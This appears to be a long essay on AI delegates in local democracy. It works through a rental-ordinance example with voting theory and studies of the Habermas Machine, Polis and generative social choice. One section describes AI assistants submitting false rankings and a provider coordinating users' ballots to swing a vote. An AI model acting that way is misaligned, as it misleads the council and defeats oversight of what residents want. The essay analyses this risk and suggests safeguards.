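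Users may also want more control than is good for their results. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could use an AI adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their own moves, or a delegate that moved for them. While 44% preferred the adviser and 19% the delegate, groups' total gains rose significantly only when delegates were available. People with an adviser or a coach often ignored or changed its better proposals.

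Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its user objects within a set time. That would suit a debate in which Ines can withdraw a statement later, but it is a weaker safeguard for a binding vote because so few of Habermolt's users ever corrected anything. Trading games also have a score, so researchers can show that people who overruled the AI did worse. But when Ines overrules her delegate on licences, she may just be telling it what she wants.

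### Changing one's mind at second hand

Suppose a cleaner says in the debate that half her income comes from visitor flats. Ines had not thought about cleaners, and might have raised her limit from 60 nights to 90 if she had been there. Her delegate is there instead, and it can either keep the limit at 60 or raise it to 90 because it predicts that she would.

Elected representatives face the same choice. Voters who bind them to fixed instructions make the decision before the discussion, but representatives who are free to change their minds may be persuaded of something their voters would reject. Anthis and colleagues took a middle course. Their delegates could adjust the position they argued for if someone disproved the user's reasons, but had to present the new position as a guess about what the user would think. They could not accept a proposal on the user's behalf.

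If a delegate can change its position during deliberation, the changes may have little to do with the arguments it hears. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had AI agents with Korean life stories debate policy questions in groups of six. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides within three rounds. The researchers then repeated the debates with agents that could see only their own messages. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same positions as before, which means that much of the apparent persuasion did not come from other agents.

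Jang and colleagues also compared agents with a real 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. Support among the human panel stayed at 59% through a three-day discussion. A majority of the agents ended up opposed with all six models. The simulated discussion was much thinner than the real one, and five facts per person is very little information. But the agents also gave less weight to an argument when they believed it came from another participant, which is a serious flaw in agents meant to deliberate.

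In other setups, agents rarely change their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), AI debaters kept their original choice in 92% to 97% of cases, even though they often expressed disagreement. Jang and colleagues found that restating an agent's starting position in one line sharply reduced how often it changed sides. A developer can therefore make a delegate more or less likely to change its position with a small change to the software, but neither setting shows what Ines would have thought about the cleaner.

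For now, it seems safer for the delegate to hold its user's position and bring the argument back to her. There is some evidence that people can learn from a discussion they did not join. The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* describes a field experiment in Finland in which people knew more about forest policy after reading a citizens' jury's statement on it. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own budgets shifted by 13.9 percentage points when a delegate spoke for them, compared with 15.4 when they took part. But the participants with delegates were following the discussion, and some of the shift might have occurred just because the researchers asked the same question twice.

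People who only read a report still miss the chance to reply. Ines might have asked the cleaner whether she could find other work, and the cleaner might have learned what Ines pays in rent. If everyone sends a delegate, nobody has that conversation. The city could keep some of these conversations by holding a small deliberative poll in person. The delegates would supply the views of everyone who didn't attend and report the group's reasons back to them.

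The timetable also has to give residents time to reconsider. Delegates could spend a week collecting arguments, then send each resident the strongest one against her position, in the words of the neighbour who made it. Ines would then have another week to respond before the council votes. If she didn't, her delegate would keep to 60 nights, and the clerk would record that she had not answered the cleaner's argument.

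## Combining preferences that conflict

Suppose the city's assistants have given the council a perfectly accurate account of how all 1,000 residents rank the options for the rental ordinance. The council still may not know which option to pass. Say it has narrowed the options to a 30-night limit, a 90-night limit or no limit, and the residents fall into three groups.

| Group | Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
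|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 | 30 | 90 | No limit |
| B | 330 | 90 | No limit | 30 |
| C | 330 | No limit | 30 | 90 |

Group C's ranking can be sensible, though it looks odd. Its members would rather leave owners alone. But if the city is going to send inspectors anyway, they want a limit strict enough to return some flats to tenants, and they expect that a 90-night limit would lead to inspections without returning any.

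Groups A and C prefer 30 nights to 90, by 670 to 330. Groups A and B prefer 90 to no limit, also by 670 to 330. But groups B and C prefer no limit to 30, by 660 to 340. Whatever the council passes, about two-thirds of residents would prefer one of the other options. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's is not, because different people make up the majority on each pair.

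Cycles may be rare in practice. If each voter were equally likely to hold any ranking of three options, a large electorate would have a cycle about 9% of the time, and more often with more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites research showing that even small systematic departures from such randomness can make cycles much less likely.

### Control of the agenda

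When there is a cycle, the person who sets the order of votes can decide the result, for example if the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 against 90 | 30 | 30 against no limit | No limit |
| 90 against no limit | 90 | 90 against 30 | 30 |
| No limit against 30 | No limit | No limit against 90 | 90 |

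The option that enters last always wins. A chair who wants no limit can get that result by scheduling "no limit" last, and could truthfully say that at least 660 residents backed the winner of each vote.

Asking everyone to rank all the options at once removes this power, but someone still has to write the list. Ines wants 60 nights, which isn't on it. Even if her assistant reports her view perfectly, it will make no difference unless residents can add options.

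### Majorities for the reasons but not for the law

A similar problem arises when residents vote on the reasons for a law. Suppose another proposal would cap how many homes in each district owners may rent to visitors. Group A believes that these rentals raise rents and that the city should cap the rentals if they do. Group B agrees about rents but would rather build more homes. Group C thinks a cap would be right if rentals raised rents, but doesn't believe they do.

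| Group | Rentals raise rents | If so, cap them | Cap them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (340) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (330) | Yes | No | No |
| C (330) | No | Yes | No |
| Total in favour | 670 | 670 | 340 |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The city can count votes on the two premises and impose a cap that 660 residents oppose, or count votes on the cap itself and reject a conclusion that follows from two statements with 670 supporters each.

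This matters for legislation because laws consist of linked clauses. One clause of the ordinance might state that rentals raise rents, and another might require the council to cap rentals wherever they do. Residents voting clause by clause would pass both. In a more ordinary case, one majority may want an inspection office while another rejects the fee that would pay for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority votes on separate propositions can contradict one another whenever the list includes three or more that can't all be true together but could be if any one of them were dropped.

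List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining opinions can meet four requirements at once. The rule would have to accept any consistent set of opinions, count everyone equally, decide every proposition by the same method and only from people's opinions on it, and always give a complete and consistent answer. A two-thirds threshold, for example, avoids contradiction in the rental city but gives an incomplete answer. Both premises pass with 67%, but neither the cap (34%) nor its rejection (66%) reaches the threshold.

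The order of clauses can also matter. If the council decides the premises first and accepts what follows from them, it adopts the cap. If it votes on the cap first, it rejects the cap and must later reject one of the premises to stay consistent. Voting on premises also gives people a reason to misstate their beliefs. Just 171 members of group B could block the cap by denying that rentals raise rents, even though they believe it.

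A final vote on the complete text would stop the city from passing a law that most residents oppose, but the drafter wouldn't learn from the vote which clause to change.

### Arrow's theorem

Better voting procedures cannot remove all these difficulties. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking. He proved that, with two or more people and at least three options, none can meet all five of these conditions:

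| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works for any rankings people might have |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two |
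| Non-dictatorship | There is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail |

Voting on each pair of options meets every condition except social ordering, because it can produce a cycle. Other familiar procedures usually fail the independence condition.

The theorem assumes that the procedure already has everyone's true ranking, so an assistant cannot avoid its result by reporting rankings more faithfully. It might do so by also reporting how strongly people feel, because the theorem covers only procedures that use only rankings.

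Under Arrow's theorem, each procedure must break a condition for some sets of preferences, but not necessarily for all of them. Majority rule still meets the conditions when there are only two options. The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes critics who think the conditions are too strict. Independence is the easiest to question. Gerry Mackie points out that, under this condition, a comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore in the 2000 US election would have to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot.

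### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result about honest voting. Suppose a rule accepts any set of rankings and always picks exactly one winner, and at least three options can each win under some set of rankings. Then either the same voter always gets her favourite of the options that can win, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

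There may still be elections in which no one can gain by lying, and voters may not know when lying would help them. Some strategic voting is also harmless. If the council votes on 30 against 90 first, honest voting leads to no limit, which is group A's last choice. If group A instead supports 90 in the first vote, 90 would then beat no limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Dowding and van Hees that this kind of strategic voting is unobjectionable because people are supporting a compromise they prefer to the likely result.

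### Ways around the theorems

Cycles disappear if people's preferences follow certain patterns. In one such pattern, called single-peaked preferences, the options can be lined up, here from strictest to loosest, so that each person likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Groups A and B fit this pattern, but group C does not, because it puts the middle option last. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

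The city could use this by asking each resident for a number of nights and adopting the median. Residents would then gain nothing by exaggerating. If the median is 75 and Ines wants 60, it stays at 75 even if she asks for zero. With an average, she would gain by exaggerating, since every night she took off her answer would lower the result.

Deliberation may bring preferences closer to this pattern. If 171 members of group C came to see 90 nights as a reasonable middle course and ranked it above 30, then 90 nights would beat both other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence from deliberative polls that discussion can have this effect, but says more research is needed. Discussion could also backfire if group C convinced others that 90 nights is the worst of both worlds.

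Another solution is to use information about how strongly people hold their preferences. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that total benefit is highest when each vote has a weight proportional to what the voter stands to gain or lose. If 600 residents each have one unit at stake in opposing licences and 400 each have two units at stake in supporting them, the weighted vote is 800 to 600 for licences. But no assistant can measure Ines's stake on the same scale as her landlord's, and Arrow doubted that it made sense to add up different people's satisfaction. Everyone would also have a reason to overstate their stake, because a larger stated stake would give them a heavier vote.

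Proportional methods don't choose a single winner, so they suit decisions the city can divide. Suppose licence fees will pay for ten equally expensive neighbourhood projects, and 600 residents support one list of ten while 400 support a different ten. A majority vote on each project would fund only the first list. One proportional method gives each resident an equal share of the budget and funds a project when its supporters can cover the cost, so the larger group gets six projects and the smaller group gets four. The same approach can select a slate of written statements, but it can't divide a single number, such as a limit on nights.

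### Comparing voting rules

The case for majority rule is strong when there are only two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that handles every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favour of whichever option then gains support. With three or more options, the simplest version of majority rule is plurality, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins.

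The Borda count gives an option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, resolves a simple cycle of three options by discarding the narrowest pairwise majority and keeping the other two. Approval voting lets people vote for every option they find acceptable.

Quadratic voting gives each resident a budget of credits to spread over several issues, and casting *n* votes on one issue uses *n*² credits. With 100 credits, Ines could cast eight votes for licences (64 credits) and six on the number of nights (36 credits). Each extra vote on an issue uses more credits than the last, so she has a reason to save some for other issues she cares about.

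The table applies these rules to the original cycle, and again after all of group C has moved 90 nights up to second place.

| Rule | Winner in the cycle | Winner after C's change | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 30 | 30 | Simplicity | Similar options split the vote |
| Borda | 30 | 90 | Options that are broadly acceptable | An option that a majority ranks first can lose |
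| Schulze | 30 | 90 | Any option that beats every other one in a pair | It ignores intensity and is hard to check by hand |
| Approval | Any of the three | Any of the three | Options that many people can accept | The result depends on where people draw the line |
| Quadratic | Depends on intensity | Depends on intensity | Minorities with strong views | Allies can buy votes more cheaply together |

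In the cycle, 30 nights wins under plurality, Borda and Schulze, although 660 residents would rather have no limit. This agreement shouldn't reassure the council much, because group A's lead of ten residents decides the result under all three rules. After group C's change, 30 nights still wins under plurality even though 660 residents now rank it last, which is a good reason not to use plurality for more than two options.

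With the same rankings, approval voting can choose any of the three options in the cycle. If only group A also approves its second choice, 90 wins; if only B does, no limit wins; and if only C does, 30 wins. An assistant that fills in an approval ballot therefore needs to know which options its user finds acceptable as well as how she ranks them.

Quadratic voting has a different weakness, since allies can save credits by splitting votes between them. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes on an issue, but two allies can cast five each for 50 credits in total. A single person could do the same with fake accounts.

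Borda or Schulze seems better than plurality for one question with a few options. Quadratic voting makes more sense when residents decide many questions together.

### Strategic voting by assistants

Under Borda, 30 nights wins the original cycle with 1,010 points, ahead of 90 with 1,000 and no limit with 990. Group B ranks 30 last, but if 21 of its 330 members falsely put "no limit" first, no limit wins by 1,011 points to 1,010. If six members of group C tried a similar trick by putting 30 last, and everyone else voted honestly, the winner would be 90, group C's own last choice. To benefit from lying, voters need to know a lot about how others will vote.

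People often miss chances to get a group decision they would like better. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) analysed an experiment in which groups of four elected a leader. Members ranked one another and rated their own willingness to lead, and the two most willing went into a run-off. In about 70% of the elections, at least one member could have got a result they preferred by acting differently.

In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that, under some voting rules, it is NP-hard to find a false ballot that gets the voter a better result. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case as elections grow. Researchers once hoped this difficulty would protect elections, but it offers little protection when there are few options. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, so a person or AI assistant that knows the other ballots can try them all with a short program.

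*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of exhaustive search in a test for language models. The test consists of 600 small elections, and in half of them a voter can get a better result by lying about their preferences. A random ballot improves the result in 22% of those elections, so a model would need to beat that figure to show any skill. The researchers have not yet reported how any model performs, and they found no peer-reviewed study that measures it.

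The harder part of voting strategically is predicting the other ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters. Each network received its own preferences but only partial information about other voters' preferences, such as how many voters preferred each candidate. The networks learned to exploit Borda easily. They did much worse against instant run-off, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, although a voter with full information could exploit it profitably. Of the eight rules, the two most resistant to manipulation always elect any option that beats every other one head-to-head, as Schulze does.

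A voting rule can be easy to exploit without giving the liar much power. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, asked how many extra honest copies of a voter's ballot would do at least as much for her as her best lie. For Borda with *m* options, the answer is at most *m* − 2 however many people vote, so with three options it is at most one ballot. In a city of 1,000, the worst case is 500 ballots under plurality and 999 under instant run-off, and Schulze's falls somewhere in the same range. They also proved that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every option win can guarantee a lower figure than Borda for electorates of every size.

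These results make Borda look better as assistants improve. Its main weakness is that voters can easily find lies that help them, and assistants may make such lies easier to find under every rule. How much each lie can achieve would then matter more. But the figures are for worst cases and don't measure how often those happen.

One assistant will almost never change the result among 1,000 voters, but a provider serving hundreds of residents could do so by coordinating their ballots. In the cycle, 21 members of group B were enough to change the result under Borda, and 11 would be enough under plurality or Schulze. Keeping ballots secret until voting closes would make this harder, but twins can estimate the totals in advance, even if they misjudge many individuals.

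Strategic voting also creates a conflict between representing a user's preferences faithfully and getting the user a good result. An assistant that submits a false ranking for Ines may get her a better ordinance, but the council could no longer learn from the ballots what residents want. The city could require assistants to submit honest rankings and compare a sample of them with what users told their assistants. This rule would be hard to enforce, since Ines could lie to her own assistant.

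### What users tell their representatives

Users may also leave things out just to save effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people whose AI representatives reach a decision by averaging two numbers. Each representative starts from a default *μ*, its guess about people in general. On average, it expresses

*λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*

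Here *θ* is what the user really wants, and *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. Revealing more takes more effort, so she weighs that effort against how much the decision would improve for her.

Suppose the default is 90 nights. If Ines wants 60, an owner wants 120 and neither tells their representative anything, the decision is 90, the same as if they had taken part directly. If the other person is instead a neighbour who wants 30, taking part directly would give an average of 45. But Ines may leave the explaining to the neighbour, since both want fewer nights than the default. If the neighbour's representative moves halfway from 90 to 30 and expresses 60, while Ines's stays at 90, the decision is 75.

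Chen and colleagues found that people on the same side of the default tend to rely on each other's effort, while people on opposite sides reveal more about their preferences to stop the decision moving against them. Using representatives never made two people's total mismatch with the decision smaller than direct participation did, although one of them could be better off. Representatives could still be worthwhile if taking part directly was burdensome enough.

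Nobody in the model reveals everything, but that is because it assumes that doing so would be infinitely burdensome. The model also has only two people and one issue. With 1,000 residents, each person would have even less reason to explain her view, because doing so would barely move the average. The AI's default could then have a large effect on the law, so the city should at least publish that default.

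### Minorities that keep losing

Voting on each issue separately prevents a slate from winning with positions that most residents reject, but it can leave the same people on the losing side every time. Suppose 400 tenants vote together against 600 other residents on ten housing questions. The tenants lose all ten, even if their assistants represent them perfectly.

One standard argument for majority rule doesn't apply to these tenants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the Rae–Taylor theorem, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting her way if she is equally likely to favour either side, which isn't true of someone in a permanent minority. The city could check for a permanent minority by recording how often each group loses over a year. If tenants almost always lose, it could divide some budgets proportionally or protect certain interests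 as rights.

Vote trading is another remedy. Suppose 300 tenants would gain 10 units each from licences, while everyone else would lose 2. A separate group of 300 parents would gain 10 each from closing a street outside a school, and everyone else would again lose 2. Each proposal loses by 700 to 300 on its own. If the tenants and parents support each other's proposal, both pass with 600 votes, and the city as a whole gains.

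| Outcome | Each tenant | Each parent | Each of the other 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pass | +8 | +8 | −4 |
| Only licences pass | +10 | −2 | −2 |

Parties and slates can arrange such deals in advance, but this is harder when residents vote issue by issue. Assistants could search for trades among thousands of people, but they would also find harmful ones. If each proposal harmed everyone else by 5 units instead of 2, tenants and parents would still gain 5 each from the deal, but the other 400 would lose 10 each, and the city would be worse off overall.

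Even a good trade may not last. The other 400 can offer to accept licences if the tenants drop the school street, which suits both groups. The parents can then offer to join the 400 in rejecting both measures, which suits both of those groups. Tenants and parents are then back where they started, with a reason to make their original deal again. With faster bargaining, the city could just repeat this cycle more quickly.

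Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel without making deals, but licences would still lose here. If residents spend all 100 credits and cast votes on the two proposals in proportion to their stakes, each tenant would cast about ten votes for licences, each parent two against, and each of the other 400 about seven against. Licences would lose by roughly 3,400 votes to 2,900, because the 400 have nothing else to spend their credits on. The tenants would have a better chance if the same ballot included an issue that mattered more to everyone else.

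## Writing a statement that a divided group will accept

Voters can only choose among options that someone has already written. Residents split between 30 nights, 90 nights and no limit might all accept a text that isn't on the ballot, such as 60 nights for whole flats and no limit for spare rooms. With Polis, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice, people write and vote for themselves, and software helps find wording they can accept.

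### Mapping opinion with Polis

On Polis, an opinion-mapping tool that Taiwan has used, participants can post short statements, such as "Hosts should give their neighbours a number to call at night". Other people agree, disagree or pass. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that divide the groups and statements that have support in every group.

Suppose 700 residents are in a group that mostly wants restrictions on rentals, and 300 are in a group that mostly doesn't. One way to find common ground is to score each proposed statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support for it.

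| Statement | Support among the 700 | Support among the 300 | Support overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit every home to 60 nights | 95% | 15% | 71% | 0.14 |
| Give neighbours a night-time number | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

An ordinary poll would put the 60-night limit slightly ahead. The product is low whenever either group mostly disagrees, so it puts the phone number far ahead. It is a good way to search for common ground but a poor way to make decisions, because 300 residents could block almost anything the other 700 wanted.

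*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools like Polis make little use of the meaning of what people write, and that voting on separate statements can miss the reasons behind them. Polis also cannot combine ideas. If one resident proposes licences and another proposes exempting spare rooms, both groups might accept the two together, but that combination won't appear in the results unless someone posts it.

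### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, writes new statements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compare it to a mediator who meets each person privately before proposing a text to the group.

Suppose Ines, Viktor, the cleaner, the owner of six flats and one of the retired couple form a group. Each has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, which the others don't see. One language model drafts candidate statements from the five opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and the software combines these predictions using a ranked voting rule such as the Schulze method. The five residents then choose the winner by ranking the leading statements themselves.

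If the winning statement would license every host and limit all homes to 60 nights, the retired woman might object that she is at home when guests stay, and Viktor might ask for a phone number to call at night. The models use the original opinions, the first statement and these criticisms to write new candidates. After another round of predicted and real rankings, each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

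The predicted election saves people from reading dozens of drafts. When the researchers removed different parts of the system, they found that the predicted election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. But if the prediction is wrong, the system can discard a draft the group would have liked before anyone sees it.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In 75 groups of six, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one member as the mediator, trained them, and paid them a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for those statements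 being longer.

These mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the criticism round, so an experienced mediator who could ask questions might do better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

The criticism round seems useful. In three larger sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured it only because they had spent longer on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements did not use the criticisms. Groups ranked these statements lower than the ones that did.

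The researchers measured division as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In a separate experiment, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not rise.

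The benefit may not depend on AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when human mediators' statements beat the machine's. The main advantage of software could then be that it can produce statements in seconds for many groups at once.

The researchers also tested whether the machine favours majorities. They used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, based on its meaning. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions carried 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

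This is good evidence that the machine doesn't just repeat the majority's view, but a statement's place on a single line doesn't show whether it keeps people's reasons and conditions. Viktor's phone number could be left out without changing the statement's place on the line. Jarrett and colleagues found that their mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so such omissions are a real risk.

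Finally, the researchers held an online assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts. However, the assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

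### Including everyone without losing the discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to do three things at once: include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully. A referendum includes everyone on equal terms but doesn't require careful thought. A deliberative poll treats participants equally and has them think carefully, but it includes only a small sample. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues ask whether AI mediation could ease this trade-off.

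Language models can now read a thousand opinions at once, but the original experiments tested groups of no more than five. The assessment warns that a statement written to please a very large group might be short and bland, as the winning statements on Habermolt often were. It suggests working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. The tables would be grouped into ten clusters, and the machine would look for agreement among the tables in each cluster, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

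As with small committees of delegates, merging statements in stages could drop an unusual view, or even a fairly common one. If 100 of the 1,000 residents share a view and the city spreads them evenly, each table has only one of them and might reasonably leave the view out of its statement. The city could avoid this by passing on each table's main objection along with its statement.

The predicted election gives everyone one ballot, but equal treatment also depends on how accurately the model predicts each person's rankings. If it misinterprets people who write in non-standard English, it will predict their rankings inaccurately. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors.

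Writing in private protects people from social pressure, but it also removes the chance to build trust with one another. This loss may matter less in a consultation on rentals than in a decision among neighbours who must live with the result.

### A slate that represents each large group

A single statement can hide a lasting disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. If *n* people take part and the slate has *k* statements, any group of *n*/*k* people with similar views is large enough to deserve a statement on the slate.

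The formal guarantee is called balanced justified representation. A slate of *k* statements meets it if *n* people can be matched to the statements so that each statement represents the same number of people, up to rounding, and no large group with a shared view is ignored. A group of at least *n*/*k* people is ignored if they would all rate some other statement at some level *θ* or higher, but each rates their matched statement below *θ*. The other statement can be anything someone might write, so a slate can't meet the guarantee just because nobody thought of a better alternative.

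The method queries a language model in two ways. In a discriminative query, the model estimates how well a given statement would capture a given person's view. In a generative query, it writes a new statement meant to maximize the *r*th-highest rating that a set of people would give it.

In this example, a slate of two statements must represent six residents, with three residents per statement. Statement A would license every host and limit homes to 60 nights. Statement B would set no limit but fine hosts for noise. Statement C would have the city "balance homes and tourism". The residents rate each statement from 0 to 6.

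| Resident | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Viktor | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A student | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Retired woman | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Retired man | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Owner of six flats | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The software first asks for the statement with the best third-highest rating. That rating is 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so A joins the slate. The software matches A to Ines, Viktor and the student, who rate it highest, and repeats the query for the other three residents. They all give B at least 4, so B completes the slate.

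A slate of A and C would break the guarantee, because the couple and the owner would be left with C, which they rate 3, although all three rate B at 4 or more. But if the software had first looked for the statement with the best sixth-highest rating, it would have chosen C, because nobody rates C below 3. Raising *r* therefore favors statements that everyone can tolerate over ones that suit a smaller group very well.

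Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure meets the guarantee if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, the guarantee protects only groups whose members would each gain more than two points from another statement. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group may need to be twice as large to be guaranteed representation.

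The follow-up also limits the total length of the slate and divides the words in proportion to support. If nine residents hold one view and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split, so the nine get 90% of the words.

### How well the slates represented people

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about their views on abortion and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

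A much simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and just asked it for five representative statements, 78 of the 100 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The main positions on abortion are familiar, so a model may be able to identify them with little help. The difference between the two methods could be larger for a local dispute over rentals, but the pilot provides no evidence about that.

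The people who supplied the opinions also spent a median of 26 minutes writing their answers, which the model used to predict their ratings of new statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the 0-to-6 scale. Ines might not have 26 minutes, and shorter answers would probably make the predictions less accurate.

### Whether AI summaries leave groups out

A busy council will want to give all the public comments to a model and ask for a summary. Boehmer and colleagues compared this approach with their own method on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Both methods used GPT-4o to write a slate of statements, about 160 words in total, meant to represent groups in proportion to their size. The researchers then sampled alternative statements and counted how many would have served a large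 enough group better than the slate did, which they treated as a failure of representation.

| Comments | Failures with a single request | Failures with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings | 65% | 19% |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings | 36% | 14% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 39% | 10% |
| Bowling Green | 13% | 5% |

For the obesity drug, GPT-4o failed less often (19%) when it was given only the topic than when it was also given the reviews. So a council can't assume that a summary represents the public just because the model was given every comment.

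The researchers had GPT-4o do the scoring as well, with different instructions, instead of asking the people who wrote the comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites research in which AI judges consistently rated AI answers higher than human experts did. That problem affects both columns of the table, so the difference between the methods is probably more reliable than the percentages. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may leave out fewer groups.

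Zaghouani proposes several checks that a city could run on its own summaries, although the paper does not report any results from them. One of them adds up the important objections that a summary has missed:

erasure = Σ importance × (1 − closest match)

The closest match is a score for how similar the objection is to the nearest clause in the summary, where 1 means identical. If Viktor's request for a phone number has an importance of 3 and its closest match is 0.2, it adds 2.4 to the total. The measure's weakness is that a clause can be worded much like an objection and still contradict it, as "hosts need not give a number" contradicts "hosts must give a number".

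Another check is to delete Viktor's comment, generate the summary again and see whether the clause on phone numbers changes. The city would have to repeat this several times, because a model can write different summaries from the same comments. Zaghouani would also let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, which seems the most important safeguard because Viktor knows what he meant.

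### Whether agreement is the right aim

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. Its designers credit him with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas wants people to be open to agreement when they argue but doesn't expect them to reach it, and he thinks any outcome should remain open to challenge. The machine always returns a winning statement, so a discussion can't end with the discovery that two sides want incompatible things.

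Palomo Hernández also objects that participants write and rank alone and never answer one another. In the experiment where people read each other's opinions, agreement rose only with a mediator. This result could support either side of the dispute, because mediation may have helped people understand each other, or a well-written compromise may have persuaded people who had never had to defend their views.

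The designers judge the machine by its efficiency, fairness and scalability. Palomo Hernández argues that these standards look neutral but hide value judgements. In his view, they favour quick results and treat people's preferences as something to satisfy, when deliberation should also help people decide what to want. He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, saying that it maximises the group's average agreement. That is true of one version of a 2022 predecessor, but the current machine combines rankings instead. Choosing a rule for combining them is still a choice about how much weight minorities get.

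In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is and what idea of rationality it assumes. The first doubt arises in the rental city, where the retired woman might endorse a 60-night limit because she finds it reasonable or because she is tired of objecting, and her rating would look the same either way.

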